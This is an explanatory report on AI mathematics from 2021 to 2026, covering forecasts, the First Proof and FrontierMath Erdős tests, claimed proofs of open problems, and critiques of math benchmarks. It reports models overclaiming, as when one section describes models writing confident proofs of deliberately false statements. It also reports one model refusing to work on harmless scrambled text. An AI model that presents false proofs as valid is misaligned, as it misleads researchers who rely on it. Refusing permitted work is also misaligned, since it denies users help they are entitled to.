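The entrants to the 2021 contest had missed the MATH score by almost 38 points over a similar period. The 2025 forecasters had an easier problem because o3 had already made FrontierMath's large jump, from 2% to 24%, by early 2025. The later rise to 40.7% only doubled the odds of a right answer, whereas a rise from 2% to 40.7% would have multiplied them by 34. In 2021, the one large jump in MATH scores was still to come, and it multiplied the odds by almost 14.

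The 2025 forecasters also had an advantage over those of 2021 because they knew which method was producing the gains. Reasoning models had just appeared, and some respondents argued that they would do especially well on tasks with fast, clear feedback.

The survey also drew a different group of respondents. Most of the 421 came through a newsletter on AI and posts on X, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Such a group was unlikely to err by assuming slow progress. But optimism alone does not explain their accuracy, because respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected such machines sooner.

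Luck also contributed to the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast. The four median forecasts in the table missed by ten points on average, so the error of less than one point on FrontierMath makes the score look more predictable than it was. The survey is good evidence that forecasters can extend a trend by a year once a benchmark's scores have risen above the bottom of the scale.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks in 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* benchmark now also includes open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

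### First Proof

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians launched First Proof, a series of tests that each ask for proofs of ten research-level results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes the June round, whose problems arose in the contributors' own research. The mathematicians have already solved the problems but keep their solutions private until the test is over, so no model can have seen them.

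In the February trial, public models including GPT-5.2 Pro wrote confidently worded proofs for all ten problems, and experts accepted two. OpenAI entered a model it was still training. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reported that the company first judged at least five of its model's proofs likely to be correct, then six, and that mathematicians later found possible holes in one of them. OpenAI's staff had chosen the best of several attempts on some problems, so its score isn't comparable with the public models' score.

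The June round had stricter rules, and entrants had to use models available to the public. The best system came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. Howlett reported that this system could consult other companies' models when its main model, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, got stuck. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were small enough for a journal to accept it with minor revisions. A few proofs were borderline, so published scores for the round differ by a point. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reported that the systems still fell short of top mathematicians.

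Four months later, the team's newer version, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems. The table shows each system's score from the organizers' October announcement (First Proof, 2026) and the total cost of running it on all ten problems.

| System | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| ETH Zurich and Aarhus system | 7 of 10, for $3,200 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's best public model alone | 5 of 10, for $117 | 7 of 10, for $36 |

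Ten problems are too few to measure progress over four months. A system with a constant 80% chance of solving each problem would score seven or lower in 32% of rounds and nine or higher in 38%. Each round also has new problems, which may be easier or harder. The fall in cost is a clearer sign of improvement. OpenAI's model cost about $23 per correct proof in June and $5 in October. The October round deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no proof.

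ProofCouncil used more computing than GPT-6 Astra alone and solved two more problems, but it cost $1,852 more, or $926 per extra problem.

The round also tested a system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The system cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the problems, and reviewers found it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Across AI benchmarks, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by only about four months. AI has therefore improved unevenly at research mathematics, and a forecast about "the best AI" may not hold for the models most people can run themselves.

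Reviewers criticized the writing more than the mathematics. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. Whereas models in 2020 wrote fluently but couldn't calculate, the best system on this test found nearly all of the proofs but often explained them badly.

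### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Most of the first open problems that AI solved came from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems moved from open to solved in the 20 months before September 2025, or between five and six a month. That count includes some that mathematicians had solved years earlier without anyone updating the list.

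In spring 2026, the amateur mathematician Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem, and the model solved it. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes this as one of two significant solutions within a month.

An OpenAI model also settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture that year. The conjecture says that among n points on a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The model's argument took 18 pages, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI regards this as the kind of result that AI companies publish with little detail about the experiments behind it, so outsiders can't tell how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

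In August, an internal version of Astra solved ten well-known problems from several fields. It proved that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, and disproved a conjecture of Alain Connes that certain groups are uniquely determined by algebras built from them. It also found new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and settled three Erdős problems. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated its arguments into Lean (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

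The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can break down. In September, OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

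It is unclear how much of the method came from people. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge posted related results on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had much less to discover. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger, heavily AI-assisted result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force.

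In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, with full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which are often easier to find than general proofs, and most of the rest prove or disprove a universal statement. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) singles out two of the results.

The first result concerns the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers thin out. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the function equals zero all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved that there are no zeros in the strip to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, which removes a quarter of the strip. The second result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial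 equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the same for whole-number solutions since 1970.

Most of these results needed little human work or computing. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The zeta result did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken much more.

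In November, Alpöge said that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a generalized version. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, places all of the zeros in that strip exactly on its center line, at 1/2. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in them.

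People therefore steered this proof more than they did most of OpenAI's proofs. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. Instead, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

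1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which comes from Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the library's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted every step.

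The fourth check guards against a bug in Lean itself. Two of the checkers have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records many of the checks as they finished, including the successful compilation of all 175,187 modules. The communities certified the proof within a day.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as writing that forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035 a week earlier. They had good reason to shorten that forecast after the zeta result in October. According to Leech and colleagues, the mathematician Frank Calegari called that result so strong that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Unlike forecasters before Minerva, these forecasters had an intermediate result to consider,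 but they were still off by nine years.

### Nine percent of 4,000

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release, which makes it possible to work out a success rate:

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs, which lowers the first figure by less than a tenth of a point.

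Without the 4,000 figure, the release would be much weaker evidence about the model. The number of problems solved is the number tried multiplied by the success rate, so a longer list can come from better models or from more attempts. According to Epoch AI, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. If attempts on open problems grew by the same factor, the number of solutions would have grown about sixfold even if the models had not improved.

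Repeated attempts at one problem have a similar effect, as in the best-of-256 scores on MATH. If a company announces the one success and leaves out the failures, the announcement is true, but readers will think the model is far more reliable than it is.

Older models can also have abilities that nobody has used. After OpenAI announced the August results, people got two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, to prove the existence of non-sofic groups in an ordinary chat window. So the date of the discovery depended partly on when someone first asked a model for a proof. A sudden run of solutions may include answers to years' worth of questions that no one had given a capable model, and the pace could drop once people have tried the obvious ones.

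Even success rates are hard to compare over time, because they depend on which problems the company picks. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The drop to 9% is more likely due to a different choice of problems than to the model becoming five times worse.

Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to deal with these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered both important and hard, all open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and must produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. The models have no internet access but can search an offline collection of mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) argue in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the solutions AI companies had published were no substitute for a test that gives every model the same problems and the same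 limits.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none. With so few successes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. That range includes the 9% from OpenAI's October release, which came from a different model and different problems. The Lean requirement also makes the test harder than finding a proof. Formalizing the 18-page unit distance argument took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite.

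Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and the model solved three more conjectures, for a total of five. The successful attempts on those three cost between $363 and $1,384 each, more than the official budget allowed.

These runs show that counting only successes can be misleading about cost. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all of its attempts, including 172 failures on problems the model never solved, an average of about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten solutions in August covers only the successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI said at the time that the company had tried other major problems and failed, though without spending much on each.

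By October 29, AI systems and mathematicians had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's October release. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality. Because he fixed the list beforehand, no one could have picked the 17 afterward for being easy. The count is strong evidence that progress sped up that autumn, although the number of outside attempts is unknown.

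Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about the Riemann hypothesis. Until November, a skeptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. But for decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of very powerful AI. The Millennium Prize problems were also chosen before the AI era. Six of the seven were open at the start of 2026, and AI systems, alone or with mathematicians, have since settled two. In August, Brown said that OpenAI had not yet solved any of them.

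### What mathematicians expect

Mathematicians looking at the same scores disagreed about the trend. After the February round of First Proof, Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University told Scientific American that colleagues were in shock and that the tools were already changing mathematics. The same results disappointed Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who had used AI to solve an Erdős problem. Eight months later, the best system scored nine out of ten.

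The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that some researchers now think they can't win by competing with AI at solving problems. One of them, Saha, expects some colleagues to stay skeptical to the end, like John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death racing a steam drill. Saha thinks those who adapt will find enormous possibilities. The article also cites the mathematician Trefor Bazett, who thinks AI and human ingenuity together could bring a new golden age.

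Others object that solving stated problems is only part of the work. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling a conjecture from a box and trying to prove it. Someone has to decide which questions are interesting, and Williams thinks that takes taste and judgment. First Proof, FrontierMath Erdős and the October release can't test this view, because people gave the models stated problems in all three. In the Riemann proof, a mathematician also chose the approach.

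A related view is that theorems are not the main product of mathematics. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding. The subtitle suggests that AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it.

Both sides can cite the Riemann proof. In March 2026, Terence Tao of UCLA said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect its solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unknown connection between two fields, according to Understanding AI. If they are right, Claude and Alpöge have found something of the sort, but no one can yet say clearly what it is. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medalist at Oxford, was thrilled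 by the solution but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

Conrad supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, who spent almost 12 years on a different proof without using AI. Masullo's unfinished draft of more than 900 pages came out on the same day as the Lean code. Conrad considers the draft credible, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. Alpöge has a certified proof but not a readable one, and intends to learn the argument and write it up properly.

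## Do high math scores show mathematical ability?

Several independent programs checked every step of the Riemann proof. Most math scores rest on weaker evidence, because testers only compare a model's final answer with an answer key. A model can match the key because the question was in its training data, or because flawed reasoning happened to reach the right answer. It may also solve a familiar version of a problem and fail a slightly different one. Experiments from 2023 to 2025 found all these faults in models of the time. The best models of 2026 do well on most of the same checks, but they still sometimes produce supposed proofs of false statements. There is less evidence on how they handle everyday calculations.

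### Freshly written problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) examines how much contamination had raised GSM8K scores, using GSM1k, a similar test that people wrote without help from language models. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants a total profit of $24. He needs to make $4 per share, so he must sell them at $44 each.

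A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder than GSM8K's. To match the difficulty, the team started with 2,108 problems and threw out any that a second person answered differently or that failed a quality review. It then removed more until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

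Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every size of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that some of the test had leaked into their training data.

Even the contaminated models could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2's score fell 6% on new problems, but it still solved more than half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model over 25 times its size. The best GSM8K score rose from 55% in 2021 to over 95% by June 2024. A loss of 8% is small compared with that rise, so contamination could change the order of two similar models but can't explain the trend.

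Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone. They leaned toward the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

GSM1k can no longer serve as a fresh test, because its makers promised to publish it by June 2025. Researchers now rely on each year's new contests. MathArena, a testing platform run from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, gave models the AIME and another high-school contest from February 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). OpenAI released that model in April, after the problems were public, so the result doesn't completely rule out contamination. First Proof is a stricter check because it uses problems with unpublished solutions.

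### Changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

A model might also depend on the exact form of a question. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. For a second test, it added statements that sound relevant but don't affect the answer.

In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the model has to find the total. The altered version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average.

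| Version | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added statement | 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) | 190 |
| With it, solved correctly | 44 + 58 + (2 × 44) | 190 |
| With it, typical error | 44 + 58 + (2 × 44 − 5) | 185 |

When a question about the total number of kiwis mentioned that five of them were small, OpenAI's o1-mini and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 both subtracted those five, although their size didn't affect the count. Adding irrelevant statements like this lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65% for the small Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. Some models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement.

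Changing only the names and numbers had a much smaller effect. Most of the 25 models scored somewhat lower on the altered questions than on the originals, but GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the same models, all open-weight and under 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. Contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, the altered questions contained larger numbers than the originals. Adjusting for this left only four of the eight changes significant. When the models wrote short programs and a computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference.

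This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't overturn it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. However, the drops in so many models are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions and larger numbers could have hurt them all. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns for two models, Gemma 2 9B and the math-trained Mathstral. They didn't retest the irrelevant statements, which had caused much larger drops.

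Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened some questions by adding conditions. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes and takes 25% off any bill over $10, so the call costs 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it. Accuracy fell as they added conditions, but this is poor evidence of memorization, since a longer problem gives any solver more chances to make a mistake.

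Some newer models lose little accuracy under a harsher kind of alteration. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, and explained the rule to the model each time. For example, it reversed the word order, or alternated the words of two problems and asked for the answer to only one. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while some smaller open-weight models lost about half of their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to work on scrambled text. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the text as an attack.

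The best models therefore don't need familiar wording. They could still have memorized some answers. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 contests, and a model that had seen them could unscramble the text and recall the solution. Mixing in a second problem is an easier test than the kiwi question in one respect, because the model is told which problem to ignore.

We mostly don't know how people would do on these tests. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought that a grade-school student who understood the mathematics wouldn't be affected by a change of names, but they compared the models with an imagined student. A real student in a hurry might also subtract the small kiwis, because school problems rarely include unnecessary numbers.

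### Graded olympiad proofs

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) evaluated complete proofs. Eleven models attempted each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times, and two experts graded each solution out of seven points.

The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 of 42 points, or 30%. Seven of the eleven models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Leading models at the time nevertheless matched top students in contests that require only a numerical answer.

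Flawed logic was the most common fault. Models called crucial steps trivial and skipped them, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and claimed it always held. Guessing from small cases often works when only the final number counts. In one attempt, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfied a problem's condition, but then gave only 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that teaches models to finish every problem with one boxed answer.

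A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. Other models graded the solutions first, but human experts then reviewed them all. The objection that AI can find answers but can't write proofs therefore applies to the models of early 2025.

Another 2025 finding has lasted longer. Students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models' answers in 2025 almost always claimed success. MathArena now tests for this directly with 87 false statements. Its researchers take a result from the abstract of a recent paper, make it false, for instance by reversing an implication, and ask the model to prove it. A response passes if it identifies the statement as false or acknowledges that the model has no proof.

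| Model | USAMO 2026 | Passed on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs, but when asked to prove false statements, it claimed to have proved more than 60% of them. This second test doesn't measure only mathematical ability. Asking for a proof implies that one exists, so a model may go along with the request even when it could have found the error. Whether the model missed the error or went along with the request, a mathematician who relies on it gets a false proof. The score on this test nearly doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so later models may do much better, though GPT-5.5 still failed on 28% of the statements.

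Proof-checking software such as Lean would reject all of these false proofs. But in the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 could prove only 17% of 41 research-level statements in Lean. Some proofs would have required thousands of lines of code, and the models had a modest budget. The much longer Lean proofs of that autumn came from newer models and far larger efforts.

### Correct solutions by brute calculation

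A model can also reason correctly without the insight that a problem was meant to test. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which Grok's developer xAI paid for, describes how the leading models of 2025 "grind out" answers. In one AIME problem, the solver must rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° around the origin and find where the original and rotated curves meet in the lower right quadrant.

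Language models apply the rotation formula, substitute one curve into the other and solve the resulting equation:

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A clever student notices that rotating this parabola by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x, so the original and rotated curves must meet on that line. This gives x² + √3x − 4 = 0, whose positive solution is x = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31.

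Both methods are valid, and the long calculation is often safer, but relying on it is a weakness when routine calculation can't produce a proof. Grok 4's stronger version earned partial credit on a hard USAMO problem by recognizing a known type of graph that few contestants would have heard of. Epoch AI attributed this more to broad knowledge than to invention. A contest score can therefore exaggerate how inventive a model is, even if every solution is correct. That was a fair description of the models of 2025, but Dana Moshkovitz's assessment of a later result suggests greater inventiveness.

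Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, said OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture uses a completely new construction.

### Multiplying long numbers

In 2023, leading models could pass university exams but could not reliably multiply three-digit numbers. In *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 got 59% of these multiplications right without tools. Its accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew toward five digits.

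Accumulating errors explain only part of this fall. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by the school method takes nine one-digit multiplications, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If errors were independent and equally likely at each step, 59% accuracy on three-digit problems would imply about 0.59^(25/9), or 23%, on five-digit problems, but the actual scores were lower.

Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were matching pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training. To test this, they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step. Even when an answer was wrong, the digits that a shortcut could produce tended to be right. The last digit of 347 × 826, for example, depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, so a model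 can get the final 2 without doing the rest of the multiplication.

For most practical purposes, a model doesn't need to multiply in text if it can use a calculator or run code. But tools can remove the difficulty that a test is supposed to measure. One AIME problem asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A student has to find a pattern, but a short program can check all 387 million triples. Epoch AI therefore advised readers to disregard the AIME scores that xAI reported for Grok 4 when it could run code.

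Training has also changed since 2023. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate answers and worked solutions, whereas reasoning models also learn from their own attempts and write much longer solutions. In the 2025 olympiad test, Petrov and colleagues found that the models, working without tools, were generally strong at algebra and arithmetic. Olympiad proofs rarely require ten-digit products, so this result doesn't show that the models could multiply numbers of any length. But the 59% figure is for GPT-4 and isn't a fair estimate for current models.

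### Numbers in everyday text

Mahendra, Spina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task*, gave 49 open models pairs of sentences containing numbers. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The table shows the highest accuracy among the leading models in each family.

| Skill | Sample pair | Correct label | Best accuracy |
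|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sam had 9 dimes and got 7 more; he has 16 | Follows | 65.1% |
| Limits | Rasik walked less than 80 m; he walked less than 20 m | Could be either | 68.9% |
| Comparison | Willy has 1,400 crayons and Lucy 290; Lucy has more | Contradicts | 80.1% |
| Digits and words | John has 16 shirts; he has sixteen shirts | Follows | 97.3% |
| Units | A hoard weighs 285 kilograms; it weighs 285 grams | Contradicts | 90.6% |

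The models were much better at recognizing different ways of writing a number than at drawing conclusions from numbers. They did especially badly when the text didn't contain enough information to decide. Extra training in mathematics didn't improve results on every task. DeepSeek's math model scored 8.6 points higher than its general chat model on arithmetic but 9.1 points lower on limits.

These results are weak evidence about today's leading chatbots, because the large language models in the study had only 1.5 to 12 billion parameters and Mahendra and colleagues didn't ask them to write out their steps. Accuracy fell as the numbers got larger, a weakness people share, according to the behavioral studies the paper cites.

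More recently, chatbots miscalculated taxes in the March 2026 test because they put the wrong numbers into the calculation, so a calculator wouldn't have helped. Newer models may do better, but high scores on competition problems don't show that they will, because those problems supply exactly the numbers needed.

AI models are better at math problems with pictures than they used to be. On the 2025 Kangaroo, a middle-school contest with many visual puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 94.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.3%. *Beyond Benchmarks* still counts visual problems as a weakness, because people find the Kangaroo much easier than the AIME.

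### Mathematical modeling

Applied mathematics usually begins with a messy situation instead of a stated problem. In *How Far Are We?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 97 problems from China's mathematical modeling contest for postgraduates. In one problem, the solver gets radar readings from several sensors and must find the path of a maneuvering target. The solver has to choose assumptions, build a model, compute a solution and check whether the results make sense.

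Experts helped write separate criteria for each stage of each problem, and a language model scored the reports out of ten. The models being tested did nearly as well as experts at identifying and stating the problem. They earned about 4 to 6 points for choosing assumptions, building the mathematical model and solving it, and typically 2 or 3 for writing code and validating the results. Many reports contained no solution that anyone could check, or code that didn't run. The models rarely went back and fixed early mistakes, which then affected everything that followed.

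Among Qwen models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones understood the problems better but were hardly any better at carrying out the solutions. The study also included a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, but it came from a newer generation, so any difference between it and the smaller models could be due to training as well as size. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar split between understanding and execution in some models on school problems about conic sections.

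The finding is good evidence that size alone doesn't fix poor execution, but much weaker evidence about the best current models. Besides the Qwen family, Liu and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini and two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2. In May 2025, o4-mini had the highest average score on MathArena's tests, at 45%. A year later, GPT-5.5 averaged 84%. Increasing model size also did little to improve competition mathematics scores in 2021, shortly before new training methods raised them.

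### Memorization and new proofs

The proofs of open problems in 2026 are the best evidence that models do more than repeat what they have read, because a model can't memorize a proof that doesn't exist yet. This argument fails for some easier problems, since a few Erdős problems listed as open already had solutions in old papers, where a model could have found them. It holds for the Riemann hypothesis, because a published proof could not have gone unnoticed.

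Pattern matching is harder to rule out if the term includes combining known methods in a new way. The Riemann proof began with an adaptation of Stepanov's 1969 argument, and mathematicians often work this way too. If this counts as pattern matching, pattern matching is enough to do research, and the label no longer implies a limit on what models can prove.

New proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability. OpenAI's October model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received. This was a historic result because proof checkers and mathematicians could discard the failures. Someone who asks a chatbot to fill out a tax return usually has no such check and needs the first answer to be right.

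## How language accuracy changed over the same years

As math scores rose from near zero to near the maximum, the three kinds of language accuracy changed at very different rates. The best models matched people on short reading tests by early 2021 and reached the practical ceiling of MMLU in 2024. Their recall of facts improved more slowly. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model of April 2026, solved 97% of that year's AIME problems but correctly answered only 57% of the questions on a test of professional knowledge. It answered most of the others incorrectly instead of declining to answer.

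### Reading

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the harder successor to GLUE. By early 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa averaged 90.3 across the new benchmark's tasks, compared with 89.8 for people, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*.

That half-point lead is too small to show which was better. On six of the ten tasks, the human scores came from only 100 questions each, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). A score near 90% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, and averaging ten such tasks would still leave a margin of about two. The human scores also used the majority answer from five online workers on each question. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. DeBERTa may therefore have led a typical worker by more than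 half a point.

Longer texts were harder for models. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) asked multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. People under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming was not enough. With enough time, people scored 93.5%, while the models of 2021 scored 55.4%. There is no well-documented date for the first model to match people on QuALITY. Newer tests use much longer texts.

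In one of these, OpenAI's MRCR, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, at least 100 times as long as a QuALITY passage. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. The test mainly measures whether a model can find a passage, which is easier than understanding a whole book. QuALITY has a milder form of the same weakness. *L-Eval* (2023) found that extracting the right paragraphs was enough to answer most QuALITY questions.

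Models also rarely invent facts when summarizing a short text they are given. In August 2025, TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported that leading models added information missing from the original in about 1% to 5% of their summaries of news articles, depending on the model. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model built for reasoning, had the lowest rate, so training for mathematics evidently doesn't have to make a model's summaries less accurate.

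### MMLU's ceiling and its successors

The best MMLU score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in March 2023 and 92.3% in 2024. Mistakes in the test account for part of the remaining gap to 100%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) checked a subset of the questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some have the wrong answer in the key, and others are unclear or have more than one right answer.

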